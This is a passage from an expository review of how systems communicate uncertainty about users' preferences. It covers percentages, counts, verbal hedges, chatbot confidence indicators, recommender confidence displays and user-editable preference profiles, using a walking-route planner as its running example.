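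A medical example from the same paper is closer to a preference display, because the percentage described the person who heard it. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, meaning that three to five of every ten patients develop one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. People who hear a percentage about themselves may well take occasions in their own lives as the reference class. The walker would then expect to enjoy the canal path on seven walks out of ten, when the figure may only reflect the planner's uncertainty so far about whether they like canals.

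Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend naming the reference class and ruling out the common misreadings. The planner might tell the walker, "When I'm this sure, people like about 7 out of 10 of the routes I suggest. It doesn't mean you'll like 70% of this one." Calibration tests usually pool many users, so changing "people" to "you" would make a claim that hasn't been tested, unless the planner has a long record for this walker.

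### The evidence behind the percentage

As with the two music listeners described earlier, two predictions can give the same percentage but rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the planner only counts how often a walker accepts quiet detours of about the same length, and starts by treating every acceptance rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, and it leads to simple formulas. After a acceptances in n offers,

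predicted chance of accepting = m = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

standard deviation = √(m(1 − m) / (n + 3))

With 6 acceptances in 8 offers, m is 7/10. With 69 in 98, it is 70/100.

| Record | Predicted chance | Standard deviation | 90% credible interval for the acceptance rate | Predicted chance after two more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 70% | 14 points | 45% to 90% | 58% |
| 69 of 98 | 70% | 5 points | 62% to 77% | 69% |

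The two records are equally useful to a walker who only wants to know whether tonight's detour will suit them, since both give a 70% chance. The difference between the records matters to someone deciding whether to correct the planner or keep teaching it, as the last column shows.

The simplest remedy is to show how many choices the percentage is based on, as in "70%, from 8 choices". The planner could also give the record, as in "you took 6 of the 8 quiet detours I offered". The walker may remember those choices and can object that they took two of the detours because of roadworks. But showing both figures will confuse anyone who works out that 6 out of 8 is 75%. The planner's estimate is 70% because the prior pulls it towards 50%.

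Stating a sample size only helps if people know how to interpret it. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, tested this with 4,800 people online. Participants read about the share of residents in American assisted living centres who have dementia, or the share of Americans who think that late abortions should always be illegal. The figure came from a sample of either 158 or 5,208. Most participants first gave a best guess and a range around it, then saw the data and gave a new guess and range. The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate what each person should have believed given their first answer and the data, and measured how far the second answer was from that.

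One group saw a shaded interval around the figure, and another saw the figure without the interval, with the sample size in words. On average, the two groups were about equally far from the ideal answer in all four combinations of topic and sample size, but for the small dementia sample, answers varied more among people who saw only the words. The average result is encouraging for designers with no room for a picture.

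A third group saw the interval with an analogy that compared the sample with their own knowledge. A person's range implies a sample size, since someone who has seen many cases can give a narrow range. For example, if a person's range was as wide as it would be after seeing about 50 residents, the screen would show that the sample of 158 contained roughly three times as much information. With the small samples, the analogy brought people modestly closer to the ideal than the interval alone did, by 0.27 and 0.35 standard deviations. For the larger effect, a randomly chosen person who saw the analogy would do better than one who saw only the interval about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. With the large samples, the analogy made no reliable difference. Kim and colleagues suspect that people found large multiples hard to use.

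People also stayed less certain than they should have, especially with the large samples. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (Kim, Walls and colleagues, 2019), likewise found that people departed furthest from Bayes' rule when the sample was very large. People seem to expect about the same error regardless of the amount of data. A walker may therefore not realise how much more certain a prediction from 98 choices is than one from 8.

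The analogy helped when the sample was small, and preference models usually have little data. But that sample was still about 20 times larger than the walker's 8 choices, and it described strangers. A planner might instead say "you've been on hundreds of walks, and I've seen 8 of your choices". This makes the comparison without arithmetic and reminds walkers that they may have more evidence than the planner. The wording needs testing, partly because neither the analogy nor a picture of the ideal answer helped with the large abortion sample, possibly because people distrusted the data. Walkers could be at least as quick to reject a claim about themselves.

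### When counts help

Many guides to communicating risk recommend counts instead of percentages, but "counts" can mean two things. Changing "70%" to "7 out of 10" helps mainly by naming what is being counted, as in "7 out of 10 suggestions". Natural frequencies help more because they show how a single group of cases divides into smaller groups, which makes some difficult probability problems easy.

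Suppose the walker would enjoy 10% of the new routes in their city. The planner recommends 80% of the routes they would enjoy and 20% of the others. How likely are they to enjoy a recommended route? Given these percentages, many people would say something close to 80%, much as the physicians in Eddy's mammogram problem did. In natural frequencies, the problem becomes:

- The walker would enjoy 10 of every 100 new routes, and the planner recommends 8 of those 10.
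- The walker would not enjoy the other 90, and the planner recommends 18 of them.
- So the planner recommends 26 routes, and the walker would enjoy 8 of them, or 31%.

The counts already include how rare enjoyable routes are, so the reader only has to compare 8 with 26. In *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, McDowell and Jacobs (2016) analysed twenty years of research on medical problems like this. They report that professionals and the public do poorly when given conditional probabilities, such as the 80% and 20% here, and do better with natural frequencies.

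Even with natural frequencies, most people get the answer wrong. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019), a collection of research articles, includes one on why only 24% of people can solve such problems in this format. Among 342 college students who answered a questionnaire on these problems, natural frequencies mainly helped those with high numeracy, who are probably not the users who most need help. A preference display can do the calculation itself and show the walker the result: "you'd probably enjoy about 8 of the 26 routes I recommend".

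Counts are harder to use when the totals differ. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reports that when a problem gave data for one sample size and asked about another, people did better if the question asked for a probability instead of a frequency. Percentages put everything on the same scale. A walker who accepted one route type 6 times out of 8 and another 11 times out of 17 would find 75% and 65% easier to compare, although the percentages hide how little data there is for either.

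There is less evidence about counts in advice from AI systems. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, judge the research on frequencies versus percentages in this setting inconclusive. The classic experiments tested whether people could calculate a probability. A user who receives a finished prediction doesn't have to calculate one, so the large benefits of counts in those experiments may not carry over.

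### Drawing a distribution instead of describing it

People may understand a distribution better than their words suggest. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) showed 619 adults 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, as if drawn from a bag of numbered balls. Participants then predicted what another 100 draws would look like. One group placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns on screen. Others answered questions about statistics, such as the value of the 90th ball if all 100 were lined up from smallest to largest.

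The researchers read the same statistics off the columns that the first group had built. These readings were off by 0.94 units on average and exactly right 49% of the time, compared with 2.09 units and 26% for the stated answers. The difference was even clearer for ranges meant to hold 80% of the balls. Ranges taken from the distributions people drew held about 82% on average, while ranges people stated directly held between 48% and 65%.

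Much of the apparent overconfidence in people's stated ranges seems to arise when they put a belief into numbers. A walker who tells the planner "I'd accept a detour of 5 to 7 minutes" may have a wider range in mind. To find that range, a designer could ask the walker to spread ten tokens over different detour lengths, which would produce a dotplot of the walker's own belief.

Drawing a distribution doesn't remove every bias. *Lay Understanding of Illness Probability Distributions* reports that people could accurately estimate the average and shape of distributions of how long illnesses last. But Urminsky, in *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, found that people overestimated the chance of extreme results, such as very many or very few heads in ten coin flips, whatever method they used to answer. People also tend to capture how much outcomes vary without widening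 the distribution to allow for being wrong about where its middle is.

The walker's task is also harder than the one in the ball experiment, where participants had just seen 100 examples. A walker may remember only a few detours and has never observed their own lasting value. They would find it easier to say on how many of their next ten walks they'd accept a 6-minute detour.

### "Probably" and other categories

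Words such as "probably" and "might" are easy to say aloud and don't suggest more precision than the planner has. But people attach different probabilities to them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) review research on this in *When Should I Trust This?* and note that people tend to differ widely in how they interpret a phrase such as "very confident". A designer who uses "probably" for anything above 65% can't assume that walkers will use the same threshold.

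Words also group different probabilities together. The planner's 67% for a 4-minute detour and its 80% for a 2-minute one would both be "probably". Whether that matters depends on how much the walker could gain or lose. Suppose a pleasant walk is worth 1 point to the walker and an unpleasant one is worth −2. The detour is then worth taking only if p, the chance of enjoying it, is above 2/3, because otherwise p − 2(1 − p) is not positive. At 67% the detour barely makes a difference, and at 80% it is clearly worthwhile, but a walker who sees only "probably" can't distinguish the two cases.

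An experiment by Markus and colleagues shows that grouping can hurt or help. It compared numbers with traffic-light colours, which are also categories. The 104 participants answered customers' emails by choosing among eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked. For two of the ten emails, the system ranked the correct reply second.

| Scores for the wrong first reply and the correct second one | Colours shown | Correct with numbers | Correct with colours |
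|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 people | 43 of 51 people |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 people | 45 of 51 people |

In the first case, the colours made the correct reply look bad. In the second, they made the two replies look equally good, so people probably read both more carefully, while the numbers still seemed to favour the wrong reply. Two emails, which may also have differed in difficulty, are weak evidence about colours in general. But the second case suggests a use for vague wording. If the planner gives two routes scores of 57% and 43% after a handful of choices, "you might like either" could serve the walker better than a ranking.

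Adding a number to a word like "probably" can reduce the ambiguity, as in "you'll probably like it (about 7 in 10)". The number has to describe the same thing as the word. They didn't match on the Dutch weather service's scale, which put chances next to phrases about places.

### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

Chat assistants can express uncertainty in all these ways, and three papers from 2026 tested how people respond. The largest experiment, by Warren and colleagues, included 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a label of high or low confidence, some with a figure of 85% or 30%, and some with cautious or confident wording alongside sources. Others had only sources or no indicator.

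People rated answers marked as high confidence slightly more accurate than those marked as low confidence, at 3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale. The type of confidence indicator made no significant difference to those ratings. People trusted a chatbot with labels slightly more than one with percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations, but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. The researchers attached both high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators couldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, and the experiment measures only how much a confidence statement sways people.

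Interviews with eight AI users before the experiment suggest one reason. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, some as the share of the answer that was correct, and some as the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings within one interview. Most of the eight still preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact.

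Hedging has larger effects when people must decide whether to accept what the AI has done. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it out from 24 similar ones. 210 people read recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept each move. They usually couldn't see which piece the AI had placed, so they had to rely on its message.

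| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

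The researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to place the hedges in the third row. No real system has that knowledge, so the fourth row is the realistic case. There, hedging made people reject many more correct moves but only slightly more wrong ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart than with the description alone. On the moves in this study, the AI's own uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. The recorded moves came from GPT-4.1, now an old model, but in the researchers' other tests, the uncertainty of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also only weakly predicted their errors.

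The wording of a hedge can also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal version did.

Their own study tested how finely an assistant should mark its uncertainty. Its 192 participants, split equally into four groups, answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each step in its reasoning, or for each word, with uncertain words highlighted in red.

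More detailed scores did not make people more careful. Those who saw word-level scores agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no scores. Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but people who saw them clicked the links to check an answer in only 32% of cases instead of 56%, and searched the web less often. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. The researchers calculated the scores differently at each level, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects. They suggest that accuracy did not improve because the questions were hard and the model's estimates were often overconfident.

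### When the claim is about the user

These results would change if the assistant were describing the user's own tastes. People can look up a drug if they doubt a chatbot's answer about it, but a walker who hears "I think you dislike hills" has nowhere to look that up and may already know whether it is true. The puzzle study comes nearest to this, since the person already knew which piece they had meant. In that study, a precise description without any hedge cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and did not reduce the acceptance of correct ones. The equivalent for the planner is to say what it has inferred, for example "I picked this because you seem to avoid hills", so that the walker can recognise a mistake.

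A hedge in a factual answer warns the user to check elsewhere, but a hedge about their preferences can invite a correction: "I think you dislike hills, but I've only seen you avoid two. Is that right?" A badly placed hedge of this kind should do less harm than in the puzzle, because the walker can answer from experience. They can't do that for something they have never tried, such as walking by the canal, and a needless "I'm not sure" may put them off a path they would have enjoyed.

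Marking uncertainty in detail may be more useful here too, if each mark applies to a whole claim instead of a word. "You like quiet streets, and you may like canals" shows the walker which half to correct. But Villavicencio and colleagues found that people checked less when they were given step-level scores, and a neatly itemised account of someone's tastes could similarly discourage them from questioning it.

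### Numbers, words or both

The strongest argument for numbers is that people can use them. LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research in which people without expertise used probabilities in weather forecasts effectively. The bus experiment also found that sentences with a probability could lead to good decisions. Numbers let the walker apply their own threshold, and let a researcher check whether the planner is calibrated. But they are worth showing only if they are calibrated, and many recommenders' confidence figures are not.

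Verbal labels suit systems whose estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish 60% from 75%, and situations in which the walker is listening instead of reading. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted labels about as much as any other indicator, and slightly more than percentages. This is a weak reason to prefer labels, because trust is useful only when the system is reliable.

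For most preference displays, a verbal hedge with the evidence behind it is probably better than a hedge or a percentage alone. For example, a walking app could say, "You'll probably like this one. You took 6 of the 8 quiet detours I've offered." The count shows which past choices the prediction is based on and how few there are, and it refers to events the user can remember and dispute. Adding "70%" would contribute little and would seem to contradict the count, since 6 of 8 is 75%.

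But many predictions don't come from such a simple record. The planner's 67% for a 4-minute detour combines choices about detours of several lengths, so no count of acceptances would match it. The planner could show "about a two-in-three chance that you'd take this detour, based on four of your past choices", and give the details only if the walker asks.

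## What confidence displays did in recommenders and context-aware applications

In most of the experiments described so far, people read a chart or sentence that researchers had prepared. Since 2003, a few teams have instead added confidence displays to real or simulated adaptive systems. Some of these systems were recommenders, and others were context-aware applications, which adjust to a person's situation, such as a phone that silences itself in a lecture. The clearest tests of displayed confidence about users' own tastes involved films and paintings.

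### Confidence about the user's own taste

In *Confidence Displays and Training in Recommender Systems* (2003), McNee, Lam and colleagues added a confidence display to MovieLens. A decade later, in *Investigating Confidence Displays for Top-N Recommendations*, Shani, Rokach and colleagues described that display and how people used it. One die beside a film marked a slightly risky recommendation, and two dice marked a very risky one. Participants chose a film to watch in three scenarios. They avoided films with dice when the scenario called for caution and looked for those films when it encouraged risk. In the neutral scenario, they looked up information about the risky films but avoided choosing them. People can therefore use the same mark differently depending on what they want.

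Most people noticed the dice and understood them after brief training, which also helped people use them better. Novices were less likely than experienced users to notice, understand or use the dice. But training greatly reduced experienced users' satisfaction with the recommender. The effect of the dice themselves on satisfaction is less clear. Shani and colleagues say that attitudes to MovieLens did not change, while Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust...*, say that satisfaction rose.

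McNee and colleagues based the dice on how many ratings a film had, a narrower measure than most users would assume. Each film had the same risk for everybody, so users would be wrong to think the dice meant that the system didn't know their taste yet. A little-known film would get two dice even for someone who had rated everything else by its director, and a blockbuster would get none even for someone who had joined that morning.

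*Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) tests a measure that depends more on the user. In most of its experiments, the recommender was less certain about people whose successive choices differed more. It was also less certain when it produced more varied lists. A low certainty score could therefore mean that the user's tastes vary or that the recommender is trying something new, and a display would have to specify which. The tests used recorded behaviour, and no users saw the scores.

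Cramer and colleagues tested a recommender that learned people's tastes from their ratings of works in Amsterdam's Rijksmuseum. Participants used it to choose six artworks for a talk about their own interests. One group of 19 saw a percentage next to each recommendation, showing how sure the system was that the work would interest them. Another 19 could click "why?" to see what the work had in common with works they had liked, and 22 saw neither.

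The confidence percentages made no significant difference to people's trust, how many recommended works they chose, or whether they would let the system choose for them again. People rated the usefulness of the percentages 3.7 out of 7. The "why?" group chose significantly more recommended works than the group with no extra information, but didn't trust the system more.

This is the most relevant result for a preference display, but it doesn't show that reasons work better than percentages. The median number of recommended works chosen was two in both the reasons group and the percentages group, compared with one in the group that saw neither. The study excluded people who had the "why?" link but never used it, which may have made the link look more effective. With 19 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the percentages.

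The study also shows why researchers shouldn't just ask users whether they understand a system. Cramer and colleagues scored how accurately 21 participants, none of whom had seen percentages, explained the system. The scores barely correlated with how well the participants thought they understood it.

### Familiar symbols keep their old meanings

Shani and colleagues used "confidence" to mean the strength of a recommendation. For example, if 120 of the 200 people who read one news story also read another, a site could recommend the second story to readers of the first with 60% confidence. McNee and colleagues' MovieLens dice instead reflected the amount of data, so the same symbol could mean either "this may not suit you" or "we don't have much data".

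One study tested 11 symbols on 32 engineering students. Each student saw a song recommended on the basis of another song, with a symbol showing the system's confidence, then said whether the system was confident and roughly how confident. After an explanation of the symbols, 26 of the students repeated the test with new examples. The questions had known answers and didn't concern the students' own taste in music.

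The two displays people read best were a fuel gauge and an arrow that was either green and pointing up or red and pointing down. The arrow has only two states, so there is little to misread, but it can't show whether the system is fairly confident or very confident. With the gauge, students found it easier to say how confident the system was than whether it counted as "confident", because people disagree about whether a reading such as 70% is high enough.

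The worst display was the star interval, a row of five stars with part of it coloured. Colouring from 2.5 to 4.5 stars meant the predicted rating was somewhere in that range. Shani and colleagues suspect that people confused it with an ordinary star rating. Explaining this display significantly improved the students' answers, but a film site can't count on its visitors reading an explanation. These students had probably studied some statistics, so lay users might find the display even harder to understand.

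Other symbols have their own associations. Dice and slot machines suggest gambling, and traffic-light colours suggest danger, as in the wildfire experiments. Phone-style signal bars are more suitable because people already know that few bars mean a weak signal rather than a problem with the caller. Shani and colleagues chose the bars and the gauge for their second study and included the star interval as an example of a poor display.

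### Who uses the display, and when

In the second study, 160 participants, mostly students, made 10,945 judgements. They saw an image with three suggested lists of tags, or a film with three suggested films, and rated each suggestion as relevant, somewhat relevant or not relevant. They judged how well a suggestion matched the image or film, not whether they liked it.

The researchers assigned the confidence scores themselves, giving high scores to good suggestions and low scores to poor ones, except in 10% of the queries, where a poor suggestion got a high score. The displays were therefore much more reliable than those of most real recommenders, but they didn't make people significantly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. People also took longer to correctly identify a relevant list of tags, averaging more than 30 seconds with any of the displays and less than 25 without one.

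This is less surprising given the task. Anyone can see whether "beach" fits a photograph of a beach, so the display added reading but little information. The film results are harder to interpret because an algorithm decided which films counted as relevant, and participants who disagreed with it may have had good reasons.

The displays had more influence when people were unsure. With the bars or the gauge, fewer people answered "don't know" about relevant tag lists. When a poor suggestion had a high score, more people called it relevant, and "don't know" answers fell by almost the same amount. The false scores therefore seem mainly to have persuaded people who had no firm opinion. People who saw displays from the start were more easily misled than those who did the first half of the study without them. Practice in judging for themselves may have protected the second group, but they also had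 less time to learn to trust the displays.

In *Seeing is Believing*, Doppalapudi, Rahman and Rosen (2024) showed 71 people predictions about patients and borrowers, along with made-up accuracy figures. People agreed with the predictions more often when the stated accuracy was higher. The figures described the whole system's accuracy, not its confidence in each prediction, and none of the predictions were about preferences.

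Confidence displays are least useful when users already know the answer. In *Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications*, Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues tested software that filled in web forms on a phone with the user's name, address and other details. In some versions, green, yellow or red marks showed how likely each entry was to be correct. Eighteen students each checked 20 forms. When a form contained two mistakes, they took an average of 6.3 seconds and got 11% of the forms wrong without colours, compared with 6.7 seconds and 12% with them. The time differences were not significant.

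All 18 students said they had ignored the colours, and several found them distracting. Many said they would check every field anyway before booking a hotel or a car. But when one mistake was in a red field and the other in a green one, 6 of the 18 made an error, usually by missing the mistake in the green field. Rukzio and colleagues think the colours misled them subconsciously. That is possible, but only 2 of the 18 made an error when both mistakes were in green fields. The students may have stopped looking once they found the mistake in the red field, or the result may be chance.

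*Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence* (Antifakos, Kern and colleagues, 2005) reports a more encouraging result with a simulated phone that chose its own ring mode. Fourteen students watched short videos of everyday situations, such as riding a tram or attending a lecture, and said how much they would want to check the phone's choice. They did so with and without a bar showing the phone's confidence, which the researchers set at 50%, 70% or 90%. The bar made students less inclined to check when it showed 70% or 90%, but not when it showed 50%. Antifakos and colleagues infer that people shown no bar already assume the phone is right more than half the time.

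The right ring mode depends partly on a person's preferences, so this task is more like the walker's than form-filling is. But the students were imagining each situation, and the confidence levels were simulated. Antifakos and colleagues describe the result as increased trust, although they measured intended reliance. The two can differ, since a person can trust a phone and still check it before a lecture.

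A simple calculation helps to explain why the phone's display had an effect and the form's did not. Suppose checking costs 1 point of effort and always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs L points. If p is the chance that the system is right, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > 1, or equally when p < 1 − 1/L

The costs in this table are invented, and the last three columns show the best action at each confidence level used in the phone experiment.

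| Mistake | Cost (L) | Check if confidence is below | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone vibrates instead of ringing on a tram | 1.5 | 33% | leave | leave | leave |
| Phone rings in a lecture | 5 | 80% | check | check | leave |
| Wrong address on a hotel booking | 20 | 95% | check | check | check |

The confidence level changes what the person should do only in the lecture. On the tram they can ignore the display, and for the hotel booking they should check regardless of what it shows. Similarly, a walker choosing between two familiar streets has little need for the planner's confidence, but it matters more for a 9-minute detour on a morning when it's important to be on time.

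Users can also learn how reliable a system is without a display, if they find out quickly whether its suggestions were good. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) tested this with music. Before hearing a song, people saw a prediction that they would like or dislike it, from systems that were right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. Their trust reflected each system's accuracy within the first ten trials. A model of their responses suggested that, with the least accurate system, they expected to enjoy a song less after a "like" prediction than after a "dislike" one. A label giving a system's overall accuracy may therefore soon become redundant, at least for short songs. A display could still help users judge which individual suggestions are weak, because experience is less help with that.

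### Honesty can make a good decision look bad

In 2011, Lim and Dey tested how explanations affected people's impressions of two applications, one that used location and one that recognised sounds. Neither modelled the user's preferences. Explanations improved impressions when the application was highly certain, and worsened them when it behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty.

A well-calibrated system will often express doubt about suggestions that turn out to be good. If the planner makes ten suggestions with 60% confidence, about six should be good, but the walker will have seen all six with an admission of doubt. A planner that made the same suggestions without stating its confidence might seem more competent. Something similar may explain why training reduced satisfaction among experienced MovieLens users, who perhaps learned that recommendations they had trusted were uncertain.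 They may also just have disliked being taught about a site they already knew.

If the planner is often wrong, the walker should think less of it. A display does harm when it puts people off good suggestions as much as bad ones. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which hedging had this effect, lowering people's confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy. A company that judges a display only by user satisfaction will be tempted to remove it, even if it helps people avoid bad suggestions. The company should also measure whether people reject more of the bad suggestions than of the good ones.

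First impressions can also change with practice. Chen and colleagues compared the system described earlier, which lets people set and revise targets, with simpler ways of stating preferences. Their system included a sensitivity analysis, which generally shows how results change when the inputs change. Participants found the system more complex, and at first it had no significant advantage on a behavioural measure of their confidence in their decisions. By the fourth trial, it scored higher than all the alternatives. This result concerns people's confidence in their own decisions, not the system's confidence in its predictions, but it suggests that researchers may underrate an unfamiliar display if they test it in only one session.

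### Hiding weak recommendations or marking them

A designer worried about these effects could leave out low-confidence recommendations. *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (2026) used recorded data to test two ways of doing this. One refused requests when the system's confidence was too low, and the other cut low-confidence items from the end of each list. Both improved the measured quality of the remaining recommendations.

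But that measure doesn't count what users lose. Suppose the planner has ten routes to recommend, four with an 80% chance of pleasing the walker and six with a 45% chance. If it shows all ten, the walker should like 5.9 of them on average, or 59%. If it hides the weaker six, the walker should like 3.2 of the remaining four, or 80%. The success rate rises, but the walker misses an average of 2.7 routes they would have liked. The planner also gets no new evidence about the hidden routes, so its predictions about them stay uncertain.

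Shani and colleagues raise two other objections to hiding weaker suggestions. A short or empty list can look like a malfunction, and someone has to decide how much confidence is enough. If the planner marks them instead, the walker can set a different standard each time. They might accept only strong suggestions on the way to work but try a doubtful one on a free Sunday. The MovieLens scenarios suggest that people use marks this way.

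None of these studies directly compared hiding with marking. Hiding is reasonable when hardly anyone would want the weak suggestion, or when a bad one would cause serious trouble. Marking makes more sense when users can't judge an option until they have tried it and a bad choice does little harm. Shani and colleagues give hotels as an example of something people can't judge in advance, though a bad hotel matters more than a dull walk. When users can judge an option at a glance, the display may only slow them down. They may not need the system's opinion even of options they haven't tried, since Chen and colleagues found that MovieLens members could forecast their own ratings well.

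A planner could also combine the two approaches by listing its strong suggestions first and putting the rest behind a link, such as "Show 6 routes I'm less sure you'd like". The link would show why the list is short, and walkers in a hurry could ignore it.

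## Letting people inspect and correct an uncertain profile

When a walker turns down a suggestion, the planner records the choice but has to infer the reason. If it shows what it has inferred, such as "you'd accept about 6 extra minutes for a quiet route", the walker can confirm or change it directly. The planner then has to determine how much weight to give the correction.

### How much weight a correction gets

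The planner's estimate of 6 minutes has a standard deviation of 3 minutes. Suppose the walker changes the 6 to 2. Like the radiation-planning system described earlier, the planner can treat the edit as a noisy observation. Overwriting the estimate would discard everything the planner had learned from the walker's choices, and ignoring the edit would make the screen pointless. The planner gives the edit a standard deviation that reflects how far off such statements usually are, then averages the two figures, weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation.

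| Standard deviation given to the edit | New estimate | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.4 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

A designer could choose this number by checking how closely people's earlier statements matched their later choices. In the last row the estimate hardly changes, so the walker may wonder why they bothered to correct it. The planner should show them the new estimate and the reason, for example "I've only moved this to 5 minutes, because you've accepted longer detours before".

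### Turning choices into statements people can edit

The walker can correct a single number in a familiar unit. Taste in films has no such unit, and two films differ in so many ways that a choice between them doesn't reveal which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to find and name a short list of differences that people might care about.

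For films, the method starts with 100 pairs. The language model lists five reasons somebody might pick each film in a pair, phrased as general tastes. It merges these 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes, then condenses the themes into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth, action intensity, humour and visual spectacle. Each dimension runs from little of a quality to a lot of it.

The method then connects the dimension names to numbers. A separate model turns each film's description into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects its meaning. The language model compares pairs of films on each dimension, for example judging which has more emotional depth, and a Bradley-Terry model converts these judgments into a score for each film. Finally, a regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best reproduces those scores.

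A person's preference model now needs only ten weights, and it is no less accurate than a model using the ten unnamed directions that capture the most variation between options. But the profile can't describe a taste that isn't on the list, so someone who picks films for a favourite actor will find no weight to edit for that preference.

After each choice, the system compares the chosen film with the rejected one on every dimension. It then makes a statement about each of the three dimensions on which the films differ most, relative to that dimension's usual range. The size and direction of the difference determine which of five phrases it uses, from "prefer to skip" through "are indifferent to" to "love". The method's examples of high and low emotional depth are *The Color Purple* and the spoof *Meet the Spartans*, so someone who chose the first over the second would probably read "You love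 emotional depth". The word "love" reflects how different the two films are, but the person's preference may be mild, and the system may have little evidence about them.

One group of participants could only affirm or remove each statement, while another could move it to any of the five levels. For each dimension, the system averages the responses, counting a removed statement as zero. It rescales the averages to match the size of the weights learned from choices alone, then looks for the weights that minimise

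misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) + (μ/2) × (sum of squared distances from the edits)

The λ term keeps weights near zero unless there is evidence to move them. The number μ sets the strength of the edits. When μ is 0, the edits have no effect, and as μ grows, the weights move closer to the edited values. In Bayesian terms, the edits act as a prior, and μ corresponds to 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation that the planner gave the walker's edit.

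One weakness is that each statement comes from a choice the model already counts. If someone affirms every statement without reading it, the model counts the same choices as evidence twice, even though the affirmations add no information.

### What the edits improved

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and main analyses they had published in advance. One tested beliefs about participants' own preferences by asking 449 people which of two films they would rather watch. The other tested beliefs about participants' moral judgements by asking 450 people which of two responses to a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable.

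Each participant made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers hid each choice in turn and predicted it from the others. The table shows the gains in percentage points. "Live" means the settings the software used during the experiment, and "tuned" means settings the researchers chose afterwards using data from other participants.

| Change to the model | Dilemmas, live | Dilemmas, tuned | Films, live | Films, tuned |
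|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +7.3 | +8.1 | +4.6 | +6.8 |
| Adding statements people affirmed or removed | +1.8 | +4.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Adding statements people could move between levels | +1.1 | +2.3 | +0.5 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions helped in both experiments, even before any edits. The edits helped less, and their benefit depended heavily on the settings. With the live settings, only affirming and removing statements about dilemmas produced a statistically reliable gain. With tuned settings, both kinds of edit helped for dilemmas, but only moving statements between levels helped for films.

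In every condition, participants preferred a profile that used their edits to one based on their choices alone, and the preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. But those profiles used the live settings, under which neither kind of edit had made film predictions reliably more accurate. People may have liked the edited profile because it repeated what they had just told the system. They may also know things about their taste that 20 choices don't reveal. Either way, people's approval of a profile doesn't prove that it predicts their choices well.

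Edits helped most when the model had few choices to learn from. This is encouraging for uncertain profiles, which usually rest on little data. But reading and editing three statements after every choice takes time, and the experiments didn't test whether making a few extra choices instead would have helped as much.

### Adding the model's uncertainty

Participants saw the system's estimate of how much they liked something, but not how uncertain that estimate was. Suppose "like" covers weights from 0.5 to 1.5. Two people could both have a best estimate of 1 for emotional depth and read "You like emotional depth", even though one estimate is much less certain than the other.

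| Level | Few choices (standard deviation 1) | Many choices (standard deviation 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 31% | 2% |
| Like | 38% | 95% |
| Indifferent | 24% | 2% |
| Aren't into, or prefer to skip | 7% | under 1% |

The first person's profile could read "You probably like or love emotional depth (about 7 in 10), but we've only seen a few of your choices".

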